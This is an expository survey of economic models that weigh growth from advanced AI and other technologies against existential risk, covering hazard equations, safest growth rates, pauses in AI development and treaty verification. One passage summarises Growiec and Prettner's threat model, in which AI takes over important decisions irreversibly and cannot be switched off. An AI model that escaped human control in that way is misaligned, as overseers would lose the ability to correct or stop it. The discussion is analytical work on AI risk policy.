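Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies similar reasoning to one very powerful technology. Using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth that it makes possible. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard per year of use. For simplicity, people choose T once, and all of the growth and all of the risk arrive immediately. They should choose the T at which

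L = g/δ.

Population size and the discount rate do not affect the result, because both the gains and the losses extend to everyone and to all later years. Only the ratio of growth to hazard matters. If AI brought twice as much growth at twice the yearly hazard, people would use it for half as long and end up with the same wealth and the same total risk.

Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so L is roughly 6. He assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and considers hazards of 1% and 2% a year, which he calls "completely made up".

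At a 1% hazard, people should use AI until L reaches 10. With γ at 1, this takes 40 years, makes them 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With γ at 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, they should stop after about eight years, with an 8% risk. At a 2% hazard, the ratio of growth to hazard is 5, which is below the current value of L, so people should not use AI at all. With γ at 1, doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% reduces the time people should use AI from 40 years to zero, but nobody can tell these hazards apart in advance.

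People with different incomes would also disagree. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly hazard of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, while the average American should accept no more than about 1.7%. Building a dangerous technology would expose both to the same risk.

### If the technology also extends lives

Jones then considers a one-time chance of extinction when people introduce AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that his planner would accept. The row for γ = 1.5 comes from putting that value into his equations.

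| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk, because there is a limit to how good a year of life can be. When γ is 1 or less, there is no limit, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing and thinks it supports the usual practice of assuming a γ above 1.

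Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does. An extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer, so it can compensate for a risk of death in a way that extra consumption cannot. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and everyone is equally happy, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time. A planner who wants to maximize total happiness would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% in exchange.

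Caring more about the distant future can strengthen this effect. If AI brings infinite consumption but no gain in lifespan, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the planner counts the longer lives of a vast number of future people.

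These high figures depend on Jones's assumption that, without AI, the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medical research could also double lifespans, but more slowly, AI would only bring the gain forward, and the planner should accept much less risk for it. Jones also notes that his planner regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse would accept less risk.

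Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion. They study AI that does all economically valuable work better than people, and they expect it to take over important decisions because firms and governments that kept slower humans in charge would fall behind. In their model, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and may prefer not to develop such AI at all if some of the risk cannot be removed. They say that only unlimited welfare gains would overturn this result, and that even then the planner would pay large amounts for safety.

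They also expect faster growth than Jones does, perhaps 20% to 30% a year, in line with the historical growth of computing power. When welfare has a limit, faster growth has little effect on the acceptable risk. In Jones's equations, raising growth from 10% to 30% increases that risk only from 4.9% to 6.3% if γ is 2 and lifespans stay the same.

The two accounts differ more over timing than over growth. In Jones's one-time gamble, humanity learns immediately whether it has survived. Growiec and Prettner include cases in which extinction comes later, because a hidden risk materialises or the AI gains a new ability. They think a takeover would be irreversible, so people could not respond to such a danger by switching the AI off. A single invention would then create a danger that lasts beyond the moment of invention.

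### When speed changes the risk of each step

All of these calculations ask how much risk to accept in exchange for wealth or longer lives. To find out whether the pace of invention affects the risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their hazard equation:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep for themselves. The new term contains the speed of progress, Ȧ, and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly this speed raises the hazard.

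A civilization that moves twice as fast spends half as long on each step. If nobody changes safety policy, the risk of each step is therefore proportional to Ȧ^ζ/Ȧ, or Ȧ^(ζ−1). When ζ is 0, doubling the speed halves the risk of each step, as in the model of state risk. When ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the risk of each step. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the time, so the risk of each step doubles.

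The urn and roulette models both have a ζ of 1, because the danger of one experiment does not depend on how many others are under way. Gan likewise assumes that the danger of training a stronger AI model depends on how far its abilities advance, not how quickly. Slowing down therefore leaves this danger unchanged, though a complete pause suspends it while the pause lasts.

If twice as many experiments had to share the same few inspectors, accidents might more than double, and ζ would be above 1. If most of the danger came from keeping a laboratory open at all, doubling its experiments would less than double the risk, and ζ would be below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the value of ζ open, and it could well differ between biology, AI and other fields.

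A separate question is whether later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant rate, the speed of progress alone cannot explain a rising hazard. Anyone who thinks the hazard comes from new inventions and has risen must then believe that each percentage point of progress has become more dangerous.

If invention is the only source of danger, stopping completely is always the safest choice, even when ζ is below 1 and fast growth is safer than slow growth. A civilization that keeps growing, however slowly, eventually faces the danger of every new invention, while one that stops avoids the danger of all later inventions. With ζ below 1, a partial slowdown is therefore worse than either keeping the old pace or stopping.

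### Protection that covers many experiments at once

Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous. When progress speeds up, the hazard rises, so each sacrifice for safety prevents more harm and a sensible planner makes larger ones. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has started to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With the paper's simulation values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit on ζ rises from 1 to 5. With the same β, the limit is 3 when γ = 2 and 2 when γ = 3. A higher γ lowers the limit because each further cut in consumption then hurts more, so the planner responds less to the added danger.

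Survival without ever-falling consumption also requires β to exceed α + ζ, which rules out many of the larger values of ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that, given this restriction, the condition for acceleration to help always holds when γ is at most 2, unless the danger of each additional unit of technology falls faster than technology rises. They think accelerations would tend to lower transition risk once safety efforts are under way, because standard estimates of γ are in that range.

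But this requires a very large response. If ζ = 2, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, and progress briefly doubles in speed, the risk of each step would double without a change in policy. The planner in the model instead cuts consumption by 43% while the acceleration lasts, which reduces the risk of each step to about two-thirds of its level before the acceleration. A government that could not persuade people to accept such a cut would get a smaller benefit or none.

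Until the planner starts to make sacrifices, the limit on ζ remains 1. In the simulation, this stage lasts another 25 years. An acceleration during those years would therefore raise total risk if ζ were above 1, even with ideal policy.

The result also depends on whether a safety measure can cover several experiments at once. Suppose a society would have to halve its consumption to halve the risk of two experiments. It has to make this sacrifice twice if it runs them one after the other, but only once if it runs them together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the danger from every biological experiment under way. They contrast this with safety equipment, which each laboratory needs separately, and acknowledge that their equation overstates the advantage of running experiments together.

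If every experiment needs its own protection, the advantage disappears. Doubling the number of experiments a year doubles the yearly cost of protecting them, which leaves people with less to consume and slightly less willing to pay for the safety of each experiment. Faster progress would therefore make each experiment somewhat more dangerous, even when ζ is 1. In practice, societies use both protection that covers many dangers at once, such as disease surveillance and hospitals, and protection against particular dangers, such as containment equipment and the testing of a specific AI model.

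### The safest growth rate

A civilization that already has nuclear weapons and keeps inventing faces risk from both the weapons it has and the technologies it has yet to invent. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise earlier work on growth and existential risk for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and find that the safest growth rate is typically positive.

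A simple calculation shows why. Let s be the state hazard, the part of today's yearly hazard that would remain if all invention stopped. Let r be the transition hazard, the part that comes from inventing at today's growth rate, g₀. If technology grew at some other rate g, the yearly hazard would be s + r · (g/g₀)^ζ. The time needed for any given proportional rise in technology is proportional to 1/g, so the risk along the way is proportional to

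s/g + r · g^(ζ−1)/g₀^ζ.

The state risk, s/g, falls as growth gets faster. The transition risk rises with growth only if ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1 or less, faster growth is always safer and there is no upper limit. If ζ is above 1, faster growth lowers one risk and raises the other, and the total is smallest somewhere in between. For ζ = 2, the safest rate is

g* = g₀ · √(s/r).

If the two hazards are equal at today's growth rate of 2%, then 2% is also the safest rate. If the transition hazard is nine times the state hazard, the safest rate is a third of today's, or about 0.7%. The next table gives the results for other values. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured s, r or ζ. The figures also leave out any change in safety policy.

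| Transition hazard at 2% growth | Safest growth rate if ζ = 1.5 | If ζ = 2 | If ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of the state hazard | 14% | 6% | 3.3% |
| Equal to the state hazard | 3.2% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 9 times the state hazard | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 times the state hazard | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The safest growth rate is above zero whenever s is, because s/g grows without limit as growth approaches zero, but it can be very low. If the transition hazard were 10,000 times the state hazard, the safest rate with ζ = 2 would be 0.02% a year, and technology would take almost 3,500 years to double. The safest rate can therefore be positive and still require a drastic slowdown, depending on the balance between the two hazards.

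Small errors in the growth rate matter little. With ζ = 2, growing at half or twice the safest rate raises the risk along the way by a quarter. Larger errors raise it more. Suppose today's hazard of 0.1% a year is made up of 0.01% from existing technology and 0.09% from new inventions, and civilization would be safe once technology had doubled three times. At 2% growth, it would reach safety in about 100 years, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. At 0.67%, the safest rate in this example, it would take about 310 years, but the risk would be 6%.

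Stopping altogether would look even better for a long time. With a state hazard of 0.01% a year, a civilization that stopped today would take more than 600 years to accumulate a 6% risk. After that, it would be worse off than if it had moved slowly towards safety, and its risk would keep growing.

The safest growth rate has to be calculated separately for each level of technology, because the balance between the hazards can change over time. Fast growth might be safest while existing weapons are the main danger, and slow growth when a particularly risky invention is near. If so, a single growth rate for all of history would be a poor target. Safety policy that protects many experiments at once also raises the safest rate, because it weakens the link between speed and transition risk. Protection that each experiment needs for itself does not have this effect.

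2PM says slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. But in the illustration with ζ = 2, the condition is just that new inventions cause more of today's hazard than existing technology does. Many people who worry about AI or engineered pathogens believe this. When growth is above the safest rate, society also faces a tradeoff between wealth and survival, and has to ask, as Jones does, how much risk the extra wealth is worth.

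Bostrom judges that the dangers of the world before advanced AI are small compared with the danger of creating it. If he is right and ζ is clearly above 1, the safest growth rate is well below today's. If he is right and ζ is exactly 1, there is a reason to consider not building such AI, but no reason to build it more slowly unless people can use the extra time to make it safer.

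## How slower progress could buy time for caution

Slowing down improves safety only if the extra years produce something useful that faster growth would not also have brought forward. A civilization that takes twice as long to develop the same technology, and learns nothing in the meantime, just spends longer exposed to the weapons it already has. The usual candidates for useful developments are safety research, laws, treaties and experience.

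### A safety clock that growth does not move

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a clear example themselves, to show the limits of their simplest model. Suppose the hazard rate is

δ = A / (1 + t)², where A = (1 + t)^k.

The numerator is the technology level, and in this example every advance makes the world more dangerous. The denominator stands for policies and tools that improve every year, however fast or slowly technology advances. Cumulative risk is then

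X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1,

and it is infinite if k is 1 or more. A higher k means faster growth, so an acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above 1 makes long-term survival impossible.

For more realistic numbers, let the hazard start at 0.1% a year and measure t in centuries. The table shows the chance of survival.

| Years from now | k = 0 (no growth) | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
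|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 87% | 79% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 84% | 63% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 82% | 40% | practically 0 |

The pace of growth barely affects the risk of catastrophe in the first century, but it determines that risk in the long run. Stagnation is the safest choice here because the hazard keeps falling even when technology stands still. If the hazard depended only on technology, stagnation would make catastrophe certain.

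Steady exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of t, so protection would have to improve exponentially too. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% today and protection cuts it at a rate s of 2% a year, regardless of growth. The chance of surviving forever is then 95% with no growth, 90% with 1% growth, and zero with growth of 2% or more.

Growth also produces protection, such as better vaccines and more money for inspections. Let φ be the percentage by which protection improves for each 1% of growth, on top of the improvement that comes with time. The hazard then falls at a yearly rate of

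s + (φ − 1) · g.

If φ is above 1, growth adds protection faster than it adds danger, so faster growth is safer even though time also helps. If φ is below 1, slower growth is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect two benefits from growth, earlier inventions and more spending on safety, and both raise φ.

Protection that improves with time does not determine whether growth should be fast or slow, but it makes stagnation much less deadly. If s is 1%, growth is zero and the hazard today is 0.1%, civilization has a 90% chance of surviving forever.

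### What a year of delay has to achieve

Suppose technology stands still for one year while people keep working on safety. The cost is one more year at today's hazard, δ₀. If the year's work lowers the hazard at every later date by a fraction s, it removes s · X, where X is the cumulative risk still ahead. The pause therefore improves the chance of survival if

s · X > δ₀.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, today's hazard is 0.11% a year and the remaining cumulative risk is 0.43. A one-year pause would therefore offset the risk it adds if it cut all later risk by about a quarter of 1%. That seems a small reduction, but it has to come from safeguards that people would not otherwise have had by the time they reached the next level of technology.

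Whether slowing growth is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to wait. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one reader started from Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% chance of a human-made existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The reader removed the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies, along with some of the risk from engineered pandemics, and concluded that the figure would fall to between 0.3% and 4% if growth stopped now.

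A reply pointed out that most of Ord's 19% comes from developments he expects later in the century. It put today's hazard at perhaps 1% per century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. Its guess was that halting growth would lower this only to 0.8%.

Both sets of numbers are guesses, but together they support delay more strongly than either writer noted. If the loss from waiting is 0.8% per century and the developments ahead carry a cumulative risk of about 0.2, a year's pause has to reduce that risk by only 0.04%, in relative terms, to offset the loss.

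Another participant objected that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, not on how much time they have. A poor and reckless society could waste any number of extra years. Governments that ignore a danger for decades also waste the extra time, although slower growth at least keeps the danger smaller until they act.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), that safety research in particular needs time. FAI, or "friendly AI", is very advanced AI whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky thought the future depended on whether researchers built friendly or unfriendly AI first.

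Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that making AI friendly required a deep mathematical theory in which each insight builds on the last, while unfriendly AI could come from many people assembling separate pieces with the help of brute computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, which he thought would speed up work on unfriendly AI more than work on friendly AI.

For example, suppose that safety requires 30 discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and takes a year, however many people work on it. Suppose also that dangerous AI requires 4,000 researcher-years of work, which people can do in any order. With 100 AI researchers, dangerous AI arrives in 40 years, ten years after the last safety discovery. With 200, it arrives in 20 years, when ten of the discoveries have yet to be made.

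Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that growth would also bring more money and talent to AI safety. He answered that it would bring them to the rest of AI research too, which could make better use of them. He said he would rather unfriendly AI were due in 2055 than in 2035. But he thought a campaign against growth would achieve very little and could be risky, and he did not propose one. He asked instead whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow.

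A commenter on the post showed that growth could shorten the time available even if it sped up safe and unsafe AI research equally. Suppose the world would have 100 years to change course if activity stayed at today's level. If the economy and all AI research instead grow by 5% a year, the same amount of research takes about 35 years. The balance between safe and unsafe work is unchanged, but people have about 65 fewer years to notice that it is wrong.

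Yudkowsky expected safety to depend mainly on a theory of how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals. Much current safety research instead consists of experiments on existing AI models, and it requires the same chips as other AI research. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that researchers working with current models make much faster progress on safety than they could a few years earlier. If so, some of this research speeds up as AI advances, and a delay years before the relevant models exist would help safety less than Yudkowsky supposed.

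### Institutions and treaties

Institutions may be a better example of protection that needs time. One of the post's commenters noted that production doubles every 18 years at 4% growth and every 70 years at 1%. Over a 40-year career, a safety official would see the economy grow almost fivefold at 4% and by half at 1%. Much of what officials learned early in their careers would be out of date in the faster world. But the commenter was unsure which world would prepare better, since rapid change might also make institutions take the future more seriously.

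Treaties take time to negotiate and enforce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points to American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms, the protocol that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Each relied on terms the parties could check.

The same paper discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would have to count chips and audit data centres. If AI reached that level in 2031 instead, governments would have two years rather than six to build the inspection system. Better technology could help inspectors count chips, but trust between rivals probably depends more on years of successful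 inspections.

### Christiano on speeding up everything

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, reasoned that faster progress brings humanity to the same destination sooner. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) expects the quality of life to level off eventually, so reaching that plateau sooner would make little difference to the very long run. He was responding to the common view that contributing to progress must be very valuable because past progress improved people's lives and their ability to cope with challenges.

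Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to risk. He wrote that speeding up everything is neutral, so the effect of faster growth depends on what does not speed up with it. Ageing and natural disasters continue at the same pace. Wars, accidents and the depletion of resources speed up, but less than the economy does. Most of what people deliberately work on, including education, science and government, speeds up as much as the economy. Since people mostly try to do good things, he expected growth to be mildly beneficial overall.

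Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what lags behind when the economy speeds up. If wars and accidents lag, fewer of them happen before the world reaches a given level of technology. But people have less protection when the world reaches that level if safety research lags. Both could be true at once, and then whether faster growth reduces risk overall depends on which effect is larger.

Christiano thought the effect Yudkowsky described was tiny. He listed five claims it relied on, such as that dangerous AI would come soon and that the main obstacle to safe AI was the number of steps that had to be done in sequence. He gave none of them more than an even chance, and all five together less than 1%. Even if they were all true, he guessed, one year with 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse, so the expected loss was 0.00002% after allowing for the low probability.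 He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

Yudkowsky objected that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He thought that some of the five claims overlapped and that others were very likely. He said he needed only two claims to show that growth was harmful: growth puts more resources into both kinds of AI research, and safety research is harder to do in parallel than the other kind. But he conceded that growth's other effects might be good enough to reverse the conclusion.

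Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano measured the effect. Christiano's estimate is useful mainly as a reminder that a small change in the growth of the whole economy affects AI safety only weakly, in either direction. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the direction, the effect could be too small to matter.

### If stagnation makes politics worse

A slowdown could also damage the institutions that are supposed to use the extra time. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that low growth radicalizes and destabilizes politics while billions of people remain poor. Others expected voters in a stagnant democracy to accept more technological risk in the hope of restoring growth, and to become less willing to cooperate with or fund people who urge caution. One wanted advanced AI to emerge in a society with high trust and little scarcity.

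The commenters offered little evidence for these conjectures beyond brief examples, and one acknowledged that fast growth had not always led to wise decisions about technology, as the Cold War showed. Still, if they are right, a slowdown would reduce s, the rate at which protection improves with time, and so remove part of the case for slowing down.

The cause of the slowdown also matters. Another commenter pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but greatly speed up military research. The commenter added that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other influence could outweigh the effect of growth. Yudkowsky agreed with that point.

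Progress in a particular technology, such as AI, can be only loosely connected to economic growth. According to Gan, the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, it increases about a thousandfold in five years, while an economy growing at 3% a year expands by 16%. Slowing the whole economy slightly would be an expensive and unreliable way to slow AI.

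### Slowing the danger and speeding the defence

A general slowdown delays defences, such as vaccines, along with dangers, such as tools for engineering pathogens. Delaying both by five years doesn't change how long people have the pathogens but not the vaccines, and halving the speed of all research doubles that period. Differential technological development avoids this problem by speeding up defences and holding back dangers.

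*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how speeding up science with good intentions could put inventions in the wrong order. In its example, a philanthropist funds reforms that make academic science more productive, and terrorists gain the ability to engineer powerful viruses earlier as a result. The best defences might come from AI, which private companies develop largely outside academic science, in which case the reforms would not make those defences arrive any earlier.

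If a weapon is due in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, the dangerous period lasts five years. With the defence date unchanged, speeding up academic science so that the weapon arrives two years earlier extends that period to seven years, while delaying academic science by two years shortens it to three. A slowdown can therefore help when it slows the field that produces the danger but not the field that produces the defence.

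Clancy quotes a 1955 article by the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that any attempt to divide subjects into useful and harmful ones would break down within a decade. In his experience, even military secrecy worked for only about five years. He concluded that only stopping all technological progress would be enough, and he could not imagine that happening.

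Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Five years of secrecy could cover the whole dangerous period in the example above, though it would have meant little to someone who expected the danger to last for centuries. He also notes that funders can act on this concern without suppressing science, by putting their money into something other than speeding it up.

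### What a pause in science would cost

Clancy's main contribution is to quantify the tradeoff. A one-year pause in all science would delay any new dangers by a year, but it would also give up a year's worth of improvements in income and health. That loss would be large. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

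He weighs this against the danger of engineered viruses. He uses "time of perils" more narrowly than other writers do, to mean a period that begins when advances in biology suddenly raise the yearly risk of biological catastrophe. His estimates come from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting near-term events, and half were subject experts. They made forecasts alone, debated them in groups and then revised them. The table gives the median final forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

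| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The experts' answers imply a risk of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05% a year in the following half-century, which looks like a time of perils that ends. The superforecasters' answers imply a nearly steady risk of 0.05% to 0.06% a year in both periods. The experts' figures for natural pathogens also fall, from about 0.2% to 0.07% a year, so they may expect medicine to improve in general, or they may have given less thought to the later date.

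Clancy first leaves out the possibility that civilization ends. In that case, the benefits of science outweigh its costs as long as the new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15% of the population, or about 12 million extra deaths a year at today's population. The mortality he derives from the forecasts is well below this level for both groups, even though the experts' figure is 20 times the superforecasters', so a pause would be a mistake without the risk of civilization ending. This result also holds when he changes his assumptions about population growth, health and when the danger begins.

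Extinction changes the result because the two groups disagree about it much more, with the experts estimating a yearly risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. In one version of the model, the experts' figure implies that faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of life at today's level of welfare. Anyone who hopes that humanity will survive for thousands of years would easily value the future at more than that. Scaling the threshold in proportion to the superforecasters' lower risk estimate raises it to about 14,000 years.

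In Clancy's main model, a more valuable future strengthens the case for delay, because faster science adds risk by making the danger begin sooner without making it end sooner. It strengthened the case for hurrying in the earlier calculation of the value of skipping a year, because skipping a dangerous year removes its risk. Clancy separately considers whether science might eventually reduce the danger. If it does, faster science could shorten the time of perils, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

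Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their track record is on short-term questions, though, and nobody can have a track record of predicting extinction. The tournament rewarded accuracy only on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. For some other questions, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, which measures how well they understood their peers rather than whether anyone was right. The 140-fold disagreement, on which the value of a pause depends, is therefore hard to resolve.

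### Models of a slower AI transition

Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing AI development could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. Three 2026 papers by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, model what such a delay might achieve. The papers cover the period from when AI can automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything.

The monthly hazard in these models is

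[h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is its rate of increase. The state hazard, h, comes from having AI of that capability in use. The step hazard, k · Ḟ, comes from training more capable AI. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards.

Since speed does not affect the danger of each step, a slowdown helps only by giving researchers more time to add to safety knowledge, S. Each month of waiting reduces all later danger by some percentage but adds a month of exposure to present systems, as in the test for a year's pause above. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that if safety knowledge does not grow, delay only adds exposure.

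How much a slowdown helps depends on how fast safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, while strict regulation lowers that chance to 40%. Gan models the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match the 40% figure. At that productivity, each month of work reduces the hazard by about 8.6%, so it halves roughly every eight months.

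The 40% is therefore a judgment used as an input to the model. The table shows how much the results depend on it by using other productivities in the equations. In every case, the risk at full speed is 75%, and the lab resumes the same path after a 12-month pause.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe with a pause halfway up the capability scale |
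|---|---|---|
| Zero | 76% | 87% |
| Half of Gan's value | 57% | 77% |
| Gan's value | 40% | 67% |
| Twice Gan's value | 17% | 53% |

A late pause is much less useful because a more dangerous AI is already in use while researchers work. If research is half as productive as assumed, a late pause does slightly more harm than good. But the results in the table depend on a month of research being equally productive early and late. If researchers learn more from studying stronger models, a later pause could be worth more, and Gan considers this possibility.

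Gan also assumes that half the danger at full speed comes from state hazard and half from step hazard, and that three-quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability scale. Gan assumes too that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger stayed high after that, surviving the transition would be worth less.

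*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly hazard below a limit and to keep the delay short enough that a foreign rival does not catch up. In Gan's scenario, the final AI without protection would create a hazard about 57 times the limit, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. This takes at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The government has 30 months in total, 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and it has to make them before it knows how productive the research will be.

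One policy that could work is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow the original full-speed path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to develop AI at the original pace, and can use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this policy meets both conditions, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the value over the full five years.

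Competition makes such restraint less likely. In Gan's model, three competing labs finish in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend development to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. The size of the effect again depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be, because the labs' choices depend on how much each month of delay improves safety.

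An agreement between countries to pause can become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one that cheats after two years would need less than six. That leaves the leader less time to detect cheating and respond. The agreement can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

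## What a demographic slowdown does to total risk

Falling birth rates would slow progress, shrink the world economy, and leave fewer people to share the cost of protection. In Aschenbrenner's early model, drafted in 2019 and revised in 2020, population growth drives research, and the size of the world directly affects the hazard rate.

### Population growth as the engine

Everyone in this model is either a worker or a scientist, and works either on consumption or on safety. Safety goods include pollution control, nuclear non-proliferation treaties and laboratory containment. The hazard rate is

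δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−η),

where C is the whole world's consumption and H is its total output of safety goods. The exponents ε and η measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety lowers it. (Aschenbrenner writes η as β, but it differs from the β of the later model.)

Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ε = 0.4 and η = 0.3, so the hazard rises by about 1% if consumption and safety both grow by 10%. He calls ε − η the scale effect of existential risk. When it is positive, a larger world that spends the same share on safety is more dangerous.

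Aschenbrenner infers a positive scale effect from history. World output has grown many times over in the past century, existential risk seems to have grown as well, and the share of output spent on safety has probably risen from almost nothing. If safety spending lowered risk as strongly as consumption raised it, the risk should have fallen. But he found no good data on safety spending, and his inference depends on the assumption that growing production caused the danger. If new knowledge caused it, a world that produced less but kept the knowledge would not be much safer.

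As people in the model get richer, workers and later scientists move into safety work. In the long run, output per person grows θ times as fast as the population, where θ is lower when research is harder. With the simulation's θ of 1.8 and population growth of 1% a year, the hazard eventually halves about every 280 years. If the population grew by only 0.5% a year, halving the hazard would take about 570 years. This time would increase without limit as population growth approached zero.

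### When nothing can prevent a catastrophe

Suppose that almost everyone worked on safety and consumption per person stayed constant. If the population grew by 1%, total consumption would also grow by 1%, which would raise the hazard by ε%. The output of safety goods would grow by (1 + θ)%, because there would be more workers and better technology, and this would lower the hazard by η(1 + θ)%. The hazard would therefore keep rising, despite everyone's efforts, if

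ε > η · (1 + θ).

No allocation of people can then prevent an eventual catastrophe. Stopping population growth would help only for a while, because it would also end the steady growth of safety technology and leave the hazard high.

In the simulation, the right-hand side is 0.84, well above the 0.4 on the left. This hopeful result for survival depends on research being much easier than in the estimates behind the fear of stagnation. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for θ of 0.5 to 2 and thinks recent evidence favours the lower end. The research difficulty that Jones takes from case studies, b = 3, implies a θ of only a third, even if researchers never duplicate one another's work. The right-hand side then falls to exactly 0.4, the borderline at which consumption per person levels off, the hazard stops falling and catastrophe is certain.

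Aschenbrenner calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" but sets it aside because no policy can change a survival probability of zero, though policy could still change how long civilization lasts. The online notes *existential risk and growth deep dive 3* point out that civilization might last 10,000 years in this case instead of a billion, and ask whether faster growth or more safety spending would raise its expected welfare more.

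### Baby booms and baby busts

To simulate faster growth, Aschenbrenner raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years and then returns it to 1%. The population ends up permanently about 35% larger than it would have been. The hazard is higher for hundreds of years, but people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%.

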